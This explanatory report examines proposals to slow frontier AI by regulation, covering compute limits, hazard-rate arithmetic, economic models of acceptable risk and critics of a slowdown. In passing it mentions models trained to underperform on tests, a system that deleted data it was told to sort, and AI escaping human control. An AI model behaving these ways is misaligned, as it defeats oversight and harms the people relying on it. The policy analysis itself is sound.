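# Slowing AI by regulation: how risk and regulation shape each other, and whether a deliberate slowdown can succeed

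## What does it mean to slow AI on purpose, and to call regulation endogenous?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do most of that work, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Some people want governments to slow the work down or stop it because they fear a catastrophe, which in the worst case would be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Others think governments could not do it, or that trying would make things worse.

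In July 2026 the idea gained support inside the companies, when a large group of employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate stop (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their reason was that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with an effect on the pace of progress that is hard to predict (statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

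### What goes into a frontier model, and what a rule could limit

Companies build frontier models from compute, data, methods and researchers' labour. Compute is computing power, which comes from specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A company has to divide the same chips among inference (running finished models for customers), capability research and safety research. Capability research includes training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods, while safety research makes models less likely to cause harm.

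Methods matter as much as chips, and perhaps more. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to it, and the rest to larger training runs and more data. The post also estimates that AI already makes engineers about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and researchers also need compute for experiments. Such estimates go out of date within months. The worry behind the July statement is that the overall speedup will grow steeply as AI takes over more of the research, because better models would then help produce still better ones.

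Proposals tend to start from compute and what companies do with it, because a regulator can limit only what someone can count or observe. Chips can be counted, but a published method can't be counted or taken back. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project about a week after the statement, has four options, and Gan adds what a regulator would have to see to enforce each one.

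| Option | Example | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety research | How companies classify their compute, and the safety research they publish |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models help with the research |
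| Cap on risk | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The options further down the table are harder to run. Even minimum shares are hard to enforce, because safety research and capability research often look alike and a company knows far more than its auditor about which is which. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish whatever they do with the safety share. A company that used it for capability research would then pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. The cap on risk directly limits what people care about, but it depends on assessors correctly judging a danger that nobody has measured.

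### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping their improvement. One way to measure that speed is to track the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates how capable a model is with a single number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024 than before. A rule that halved the new pace would therefore have roughly restored the old one, which few people at the time considered slow.

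A deliberate slowdown can run until a set date or start only when a specified danger appears. The AI Futures Project's international plan, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, on the view that people can't prevent it but can gain time to prepare. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, treats pacing as an if-then rule. Experts specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and the government pushes resources out of that research and into applications or safer work only when a company crosses a threshold.

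A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier capabilities, though some AI development continues. Even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, the AI Futures Project expects that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, and that companies might stockpile AI-generated data for later training.

A ban is a stop with no set end, though it need not be permanent. The best-known proposal is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want nations to outlaw advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

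These rules all govern how companies develop AI, which is quite different from regulating its use. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) counts hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing and self-driving cars as uses. A government can write rules for these within its own borders, and many already do; the European Union's AI Act is the largest example. Development is the research and large-scale training that produces the next generation of models, and it goes on in many countries at once. Koonin objects that people who talk about "regulating AI" as one project rely on the feasibility of regulating use to make regulating development look easy. The objection is fair whatever one thinks of the rest of his case, because a law against biased hiring software does not affect how soon a stronger model arrives.

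Rules about release only partly slow AI. If a government keeps a new model from the public, the company can still use it for its own research and continue developing more capable models internally. This is why the AI Futures Project's pause covers internal models as well as public ones.

### How to count the danger

Reasoning about the speed of AI development requires two numbers, though people who argue about AI risk often quote only one, such as a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at any point in the period in question.

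Take a hazard rate of 1 percent a month and hold it for a year. Twelve months at 0.01 add up to 0.12, but the chance of catastrophe within the year is slightly less, because a catastrophe in June only counts if the world got through January to May. The exact figure is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. The same formula works for any sum of hazards $H$: the chance is $1 - e^{-H}$. It also shows how quickly small monthly numbers mount up. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk would together add 0.36 in a year, which is a 30 percent chance. And a constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain if it lasts for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, draw the consequence that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero. (They use "cumulative risk" for the sum $H$ rather than for the chance itself,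 a difference that matters little while the numbers are small.)

The source of a hazard matters as much as its size. State hazard is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. The EA Forum's entry on the subject gives the usual example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect one. Similarly, an AI model already in use has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger technology, such as training a model whose properties nobody yet knows, regardless of how fast people make the advance.

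The distinction goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and his newer paper illustrates it with a medical example. A patient with severe heart disease can wait and run a small risk of dying every day, or have an operation and run a large risk once. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is on the way, but only up to a point.

The difference between step hazard and state hazard matters to anyone who wants to slow AI, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that an advance carries 0.05 of step hazard in total, and that each month on the way to it adds 0.01 of state hazard. If the advance takes 12 months, the total hazard is 0.17, which means a risk of about 16 percent. If it takes 24 months, the total is 0.29 and the risk is 25 percent, because the extra year adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. But the example ignores what people do with the extra year. If safety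 researchers use it well, both kinds of hazard fall, and the slower path may be safer. The outcome in Gan's model of pacing depends on how well they use it, which is unknown.

### Danger brings regulation about, and regulation changes the danger

A quantity is endogenous if the system under study determines it, and exogenous if it comes from outside that system. Regulation is endogenous to risk if the level of risk helps determine how much regulation there is.

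Speed limits are a familiar example of a rule that is shaped partly by danger and then changes that danger. US engineers setting a limit consult, among other things, at least a year of crash reports and a record of how fast drivers already go when traffic is light (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, *Speed Limit Setting Handbook*, 2025). Boston cut its default limit from 30 to 25 miles per hour in January 2017, and *Lowering the speed limit from 30 to 25 mph in Boston* (Hu and Cicchino, 2020) compared speeds there with those in Providence, where the limit stayed the same. Average speed fell by only 0.3 percent, but the odds that a car was doing more than 35 miles per hour fell by 29.3 percent. When Seattle made the same cut, the risk of a crash with evident or worse injuries fell by 11 to 20 percent on its main roads, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

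This loop makes simple comparisons unreliable. If a city lowers speed limits on the roads with the most crashes, someone comparing roads might wrongly conclude that low limits cause crashes. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case examined the same problem in *Unnatural Experiments?* (2000), using the benefits that US states pay to injured workers. States choose their policies in response to economic and political conditions, so a researcher who treats the policies as unrelated to those conditions will misjudge their effects.

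With AI, the loop has the same two halves. Danger can lead to regulation, since an accident or a demonstration of what a new model can do may move a government to act. In the July statement, for example, people ask for regulatory tools because of what they expect AI to do soon. Regulation can also raise or lower the danger by changing when stronger models arrive, who builds them and how much safety research comes first. Economic models differ in how much of this loop they include. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first let technology alone set the hazard rate, then add a planner who gives up some consumption for safety as the danger grows. Regulation is endogenous in the second case, though technology still advances on its own schedule. Their planner also responds optimally, which would be hard for a legislature to do.

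A forecast can go badly wrong if it ignores either how risk shapes regulation or how regulation shapes risk. Projecting today's hazard rate forward under today's laws overstates the risk if danger reliably triggers good rules, but may understate it if the rules come late or drive the work to less careful developers.

The ability to regulate may change as well. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) argues that policymakers learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But a growing industry also gains money, jobs and votes, and by the time policymakers know which rule they want, they may no longer have the power to pass it. Callander writes that their control over policy "will endogenously erode". Algorithmic progress could also weaken that control. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies,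 and if developers learn to build the same dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, a fixed threshold will miss it.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the capacity to regulate now but hold off on heavy rules until the need is clear. AI may also help with oversight. The AI Futures Project suggests that automated auditors could review a company's research for signs that it had trained its models to underperform on tests.

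### Two positions

One side argues for delay because extinction would be permanent and kill everyone, while waiting would only postpone the benefits of AI. This argument doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think it nearly certain, but Bostrom also reports a more modest version, which holds that exposing the whole species to even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation would be wildly irresponsible and that the right response is an indefinite moratorium. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches the related but weaker conclusion that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial action, which could mean a ban or much more spending on safety.

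The other side argues that a decree would not stop anything. The methods are public, the chips are on sale and, according to Koonin, outsiders can't tell a dangerous training run from ordinary computing. Governments also have strong military and economic reasons to cheat, so he thinks a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep their word. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which a frightened United States shuts down its AI labs while India, China and a few other countries carry on, because no single country can end AI research everywhere "by simple fiat". AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which collects such objections to answer some of them, includes the objection that all the effort would probably gain only a few more years.

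## Does a small chance of catastrophe justify trying to stop AI?

The case for slowing AI even if disaster is unlikely is an expected-value argument. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a bad enough outcome can dominate a decision even if it probably won't happen. The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI has some chance of causing a catastrophe.
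2. The catastrophe would be so bad that even a small cut in its chance is worth a lot.
3. AI that arrived more slowly would be less likely to cause it.
4. An attempt to slow AI has a reasonable chance of working.
5. The attempt would gain more than it costs, including any harm it does if it backfires.

The first two premises show only that a safer path would be valuable if there is one, which is not enough to reach the conclusion. The third premise is about the value of a slowdown, and the last two are about the value of attempting one. Someone can believe that a slower world would be much safer and still oppose every actual proposal because they expect it to fail or make things worse.

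### A worked example

The value of an attempt is

$$V = L(qr - bh) - C$$

where $L$ is the number of lives at stake, $q$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds and $r$ is how much success lowers the chance of catastrophe. On the other side, $b$ is the chance that the attempt backfires and $h$ is how much a backfire raises the chance of catastrophe. $C$ covers all other costs, such as delayed medicines, in the same units.

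Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe killing all 8 billion people has a 1 percent chance of happening, that a successful slowdown would halve that risk, and that an attempt at one has a 10 percent chance of success. A successful slowdown would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, saving 40 million lives in expectation. The attempt would therefore remove 0.05 points on average, saving 4 million lives in expectation, which is still a huge number. But if the attempt also has a 5 percent chance of raising the risk by one point, perhaps by handing the lead to a less careful developer, that adds 0.05 points on average and cancels the whole gain.

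$L$ multiplies both the gain and the backfire, so increasing it can't change the sign of $qr - bh$. Advocates often raise the stakes by adding all the people who might live in future, which does make ordinary costs look small by comparison. But if an attempt is more likely to raise the danger than to lower it, larger stakes make it a worse idea.

The size of the original risk does affect the sign, as long as the harm from a backfire stays the same:

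| Chance of catastrophe | Expected reduction from the attempt | Expected lives saved | Chance of a one-point backfire that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.005 points | 400,000 | 0.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.05 points | 4 million | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.5 points | 40 million | 50 percent |

In practice a backfire might also do more damage in a more dangerous world, so the bottom row probably makes the attempt look better than it is. Even so, someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent can accept a much clumsier policy than someone who thinks it is 0.1 percent.

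### How small is the chance?

Many people who want to slow AI, not only Yudkowsky and Soares, don't think the chance is small. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap on risk would allow each company up to about 11 percent a year, presumably because the project fears that the risk without a cap could be even higher.

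Researchers outside the safety field give lower numbers, but not tiny ones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. Only the question with the higher median fits the legal scholar Tokson's claim, in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), that a majority of AI experts put the chance at 10 percent or more. At the low end, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest, estimates the chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent.

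These estimates are all opinions. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which biases any sample of safety researchers. Many estimates also assume that society will somehow respond to the danger. Still, most advocates of slowing AI believe the risk is higher than the 1 percent in the worked example. They use that figure to show that their conclusion holds even with a sceptic's estimate.

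### How much risk is faster growth worth?

If AI makes people much richer, refusing it means giving up that wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks what chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for being richer.

In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of running it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it. As they get richer, extra consumption means less to them and staying alive means more, so eventually they should stop. Let $v$ be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a head, so $v$ is about 6 today. People should run the AI until

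$$v = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ is the yearly risk. Here that ratio is 10.

How long $v$ takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this, the curvature of utility, with a number $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so $v$ rises with the logarithm of consumption. Gaining 4 units then takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, because $e^4$ is about 55. At 10 percent growth a year, that takes 40 years. The best choice in the model is therefore to accept a chance of extinction of $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or 33 percent, over that period.

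With $\gamma = 2$, by contrast, $v$ reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent, so people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent rather than 1, $g/\delta$ is only 5. Since $v$ is already 6, people should never start, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Using AI either kills everyone immediately or delivers its benefits permanently. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking when the alternative is never using AI and growing at 2 percent a year.

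| Curvature | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, and mortality halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ just above 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent |

In the last column, people would turn down even infinite wealth over an 8 percent risk because utility has a ceiling when $\gamma = 2$. Utility in Jones's calibration is $7 - 1/c$, where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. An average American therefore already has most of the utility that consumption can provide. Ordinary growth would also close much of the remaining gap in time, so AI's benefit is only in closing it sooner.

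The value of longer life is not capped in this way. If AI cuts yearly mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the acceptable extinction risk rises to more than 25 percent. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are measured in the same units, since both are chances of dying. Someone might reasonably risk their life for a cure for cancer even if they would not do so for a higher income.

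Curvature also affects who would take the bet. In the model, poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In slides from November 2025, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs aren't very risk-averse. If so, the people building AI may accept risks on everyone's behalf that most people would refuse.

Jones points to two limits of his model. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people feel that extinction is worse. It also leaves out the possibility of waiting while the risk falls, which is the purpose of a slowdown.

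### What a year of delay costs

The most common objection to slowing AI is that delay kills people too. If AI would cure diseases, every death from them during a slowdown counts against the policy.

Jones doesn't calculate how long a delay would be worthwhile, but we can do so from his equations. If $\gamma = 2$ and delay halves a one-off extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the delay is worthwhile for up to about three years when AI brings only faster growth. If AI also halves mortality, the limit drops to about nine months. In rough terms, halving a yearly mortality of 1 percent would prevent 40 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, and removing half a percentage point of extinction risk also saves 40 million lives in expectation. A year of delay would therefore roughly cancel the benefit of the lower extinction risk.

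The result depends heavily on the starting risk. If delay halves a 10 percent risk, it is worth waiting up to about ten years, even if AI would halve mortality. So two people who differ only in their estimate of the starting risk can reasonably disagree about whether to delay AI by a decade. The chance that an attempt to delay AI succeeds matters much less here, because a failed attempt doesn't delay the medicines either.

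These limits probably understate how long a delay is worth. They are based on the assumption that mortality falls as soon as AI arrives, but new treatments need trials and factories. A slowdown at the frontier also needn't stop anyone from using existing models to look for drugs. But a delay of any length is pure loss if it doesn't reduce the risk. Small changes to such models can also change which policy comes out best. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that adds pauses to Jones's model, corrected an error in its code in August 2025. With the new code, some pause was optimal in cases where the original results hadn't shown this.

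### Tiny probabilities and what to spend

If any chance of extinction justified any sacrifice, the same reasoning would justify clearly unreasonable sacrifices. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger without a weapon promises Pascal an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it has a higher expected value than the wallet. Critics say that worrying about extinction from AI relies on the same reasoning.

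One reply is that a 1 percent chance isn't tiny by the standards of public policy. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Jones notes in his 2025 paper that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. The paper counts only people already alive, so its argument doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. It values each American life at $10 million, as US agencies do when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of GDP per head.

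Unlike in the earlier work, Jones assumes in the 2025 paper that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The answer depends on how well the spending works. His baseline has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe arriving after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Even 1 percent of US GDP is close to $300 billion a year.

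But in a third of those simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing. Jones gives an approximate test that multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and what people would pay to remove that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is less than 1, the best choice is to spend nothing. The baseline risk of 1 percent gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, which is 3. A risk of 0.1 percent gives 0.3. On that approximation, the break-even risk is about a third of 1 percent. So under this version of the argument, unlike Pascal's, people can ignore sufficiently small risks.

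At the same prices, the worked example's 0.05-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $5,000 to each American, or about $1.7 trillion for the country. If the attempt to stop AI costs the United States more than that, the benefit to Americans alive today doesn't justify it.

Pascal's mugging is a more serious problem for arguments that rest on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Jones's 2023 model shows how unstable these arguments can be. With $\gamma = 2$ and AI that delivers infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If the same AI also halves mortality, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. Anyone who relies on future people to justify a ban needs to explain why the second calculation is wrong. The case for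 a ban is safer if it rests on the 8 billion people already alive.

### Waiting in order to learn

A slower path might also be worth taking because it gives people time to learn more about the danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this with a model in which each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back to the old one.

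Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that there won't be one, so by Bayes' rule the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the yearly expected loss from being stuck with it when disaster strikes. The sectors where misuse would do the least harm should go first, and adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

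If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. Surprisingly, it should take longer, almost 60 years, if the new one improves by 3.8 percent.

In the model, a better technology should be adopted more slowly because it does more damage when people misuse it, so permanent damage grows at the same rate as the technology. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so damage that grows at 2.6 percent a year forever has a total present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the first year's damage. At 3.8 percent growth, it is 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500 times. The benefits grow in the same way, but most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay at the start loses little of their value, and much less than permanent damage would.

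The result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth should speed up adoption. Companies will adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage, so the paper considers taxes and temporary bans on the riskiest uses.

The paper makes a good case for releasing each new AI model in stages, but a weaker one for slowing the research behind it. Its economic model is about adoption, and the technology keeps improving on schedule whether or not anyone uses it. Slowing frontier development would give up some of that improvement. People in the economic model also learn at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, whereas people may have to use AI widely to discover what goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early experiments could be worth the risk in that case. Years without harm are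 also reassuring only about dangers that would have appeared by now, so ten safe years with today's AI models would be little evidence about the safety of a much stronger one that nobody has trained yet.

### Numbers without a track record

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and some critics think no available estimate is reliable enough to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the estimates are speculation presented as measurement. They add that governments have to prioritise, which is why governments give little attention to possibilities such as alien invasion.

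Tokson replies that forecasters can break the problem into three parts that do have precedents, then multiply their probabilities to estimate the overall risk. The first is how likely people are to build AI more capable than themselves. AI already outperforms them in many narrow areas. The second is how likely such AI is to work against their interests. Existing systems have done so in small ways, including one that was meant to sort data and deleted it instead. The third is how likely a species is to suffer catastrophe when a more capable one takes over. Since humans came to dominate, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

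The method is sound, but the errors multiply too. If each of the three probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 27 either way. That range could stretch from well under 1 percent to near certainty. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. But an expected-value calculation has to use the average, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is very high matters even if the risk is low in the other four cases.

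Tokson also argues that policymakers facing this much uncertainty can use the maximin rule, choosing the policy with the best worst case. Maximin works well for regulations that can't themselves cause a catastrophe, such as the basic safety requirements he supports. It doesn't help with a slowdown that could backfire, because extinction is then the worst case with or without the slowdown.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, so there is nothing definite to attach probabilities to. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often a drug causes it. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The US government already asks insurers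 to make similar estimates for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked them to estimate the likely losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Scenarios this specific could lower estimates as well as raise them, because some stories become implausible once someone fills in the details.

Weak risk estimates are a problem for both supporters and opponents of stopping AI. If the evidence can't show that the risk is 10 percent, it can't show that the risk is below 0.1 percent either, and those two figures lead to opposite policies in Jones's model. Someone who refuses to use any estimate still has to decide whether to regulate, and that decision will rely on an unstated estimate.

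### McGinnis's case against regulating

The law professor John McGinnis has argued for years against regulating AI to reduce existential risk. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he mainly argues that regulators couldn't tell which lines of research are dangerous, and that the danger is neither imminent nor probable. He adds that national rules might strengthen rogue states, and that nobody could verify an international ban. He would rather subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, because the work would also teach people about the dangers.

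The claim about timing has held up worst. The AI company employees behind the July statement think automated AI research may be close. Winter and Bullock give another reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress. For more than a decade, forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power and kept predicting that it would level off.

His worry about identifying dangerous research is a good objection to banning particular methods. It is a weaker objection to limiting compute or the overall pace, because regulators can do that without knowing which experiment will prove dangerous. But these broader limits also hold back harmless work, and so give up more of the benefits.

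McGinnis set out the remaining problem, enforcement, more fully in *Accelerating AI* (2010), where he argued that building a nuclear bomb takes large facilities, whereas people can do AI research in a garage. Frontier models can't be built in a garage today because they need enormous numbers of specialised chips, though algorithmic progress could reduce that need. He also expected governments to keep developing AI for its military value, whatever their scientists promised. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries immense risks but likewise denies that the safety movement's proposals could meaningfully reduce them. In the formula, these critics think that $q$ is close to zero, and McGinnis also thinks that $b$ is large. If they are right, trying to stop AI fails the test even if extinction is likely.

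McGinnis's 2010 essay raises a risk that supporters of a slowdown rarely consider. He expected AI to give early warning of other disasters, including those from new biotechnology, so holding AI back could leave people more exposed to them. He proposed instead research grants for "friendly AI", meaning AI that won't decide to harm people, with expert panels choosing the projects as they do at the US National Institutes of Health. He wanted the programme to start small and cheap, whereas Jones's figures suggest a far larger one. Grants are also compatible with a slowdown, because somebody has to pay the safety researchers who use the extra time.

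## Does regulation arrive as the danger grows?

If governments reliably tightened their rules as AI became more dangerous, there would be less reason to slow it down in advance. The most developed argument that something like this will happen comes from growth economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people give up more for safety as they get richer, so the risk of extinction first rises and then falls. If they are right, slowing technology down may only prolong the dangerous period.

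### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Pollution often rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. Economists call this inverted U an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive one for existential risk.

In the 2024 version of their model, a single number $A$ stands for the level of technology. It grows at a constant rate and is also the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction $x$ that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky methods of production or paying to detect pandemics early. Consumption is $C = Ax$, and the hazard rate is

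$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast better technology raises the danger, $\beta$ sets how fast sacrifices lower it, and $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant. In the authors' numerical example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. If technology doubles and people consume the whole gain, the hazard rate doubles. If they go on consuming the same amount as before, $x$ halves, which divides the hazard rate by four. Together the two changes leave it at half its old level.

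This depends on the assumption that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. If $\beta$ were smaller, the gains from growth alone could never pay for enough safety. Catastrophe would eventually come at any rate of growth unless people gave up consuming altogether.

How much the planner sacrifices depends on $\gamma$, the same curvature of utility as in Jones's models. While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, life gains value relative to consumption, as in those models, and the planner eventually starts to cut $x$, the fraction consumed. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and technology growing at 2 percent a year, $x$ eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year. Consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent a year. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the hazard rate never falls fast enough, so catastrophe is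 eventually certain even under the planner's best policy.

The simulation begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The authors chose its parameters so that the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall around 2049. From today onward, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65 percent. The planner sacrifices nothing for safety before the hazard rate peaks, which the authors admit is unappealing. A small change to the formula would let safety spending begin while the risk is still rising.

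There is some evidence that wealth has this effect. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), growth models in which societies increasingly put safety first seem consistent with the data. But people spend very little specifically on preventing extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about $100 million for 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think the true sacrifice is much larger, because the estimate leaves out the production that regulation prevents. It also leaves out much of the spending against smaller disasters that lowers the risk of large ones.

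### Why slower growth can add risk

State hazard adds up with time, so a society that passes through a dangerous stretch of technology twice as fast takes on half as much of it. The total hazard is

$$H = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\, dA$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which society passes each level of technology. Going faster may make the next few years more dangerous, because riskier technology arrives sooner. But it can't raise $H$ if the danger depends only on the level of technology.

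Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate then never falls and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine setting the world back to 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were set back enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. Growth can also be too slow. With the parameters above, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

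The planner strengthens the case for speed because faster growth makes the future more valuable, so there is more to lose and more reason to be careful now.

In the simulation, though, a ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of long-run survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt followed by normal growth would lower it by about 0.65 points. If a slowdown cut a one-off risk from AI from 10 percent to 5 percent, the benefit would easily outweigh that loss.

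### How the argument has changed since 2019

Aschenbrenner was the sole author of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which he announced in 2019. In his model, producing consumer goods creates the danger, and society divides its workers and scientists between those goods and safety. He concluded that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, and that even a short stagnation could do great harm. He acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research ran into diminishing returns.

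Readers asked why discovery itself wasn't dangerous in his model. One of them compared the problem to crossing a street in the rain, where someone who runs gets less wet than someone who walks because they spend less time outside. But if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, the runner would hit as many as the walker. Step hazard is like the motionless drops, because the total risk from taking a given set of steps doesn't depend on how fast they are taken.

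The 2024 version added step hazard under the name transition risk. For this hazard, whether speed matters depends on whether discoveries are more dangerous when many happen at once. Doubling the speed halves the time the danger lasts, so if it also doubles the hazard per year, the total hazard stays the same. If it quadruples the hazard per year, the total doubles.

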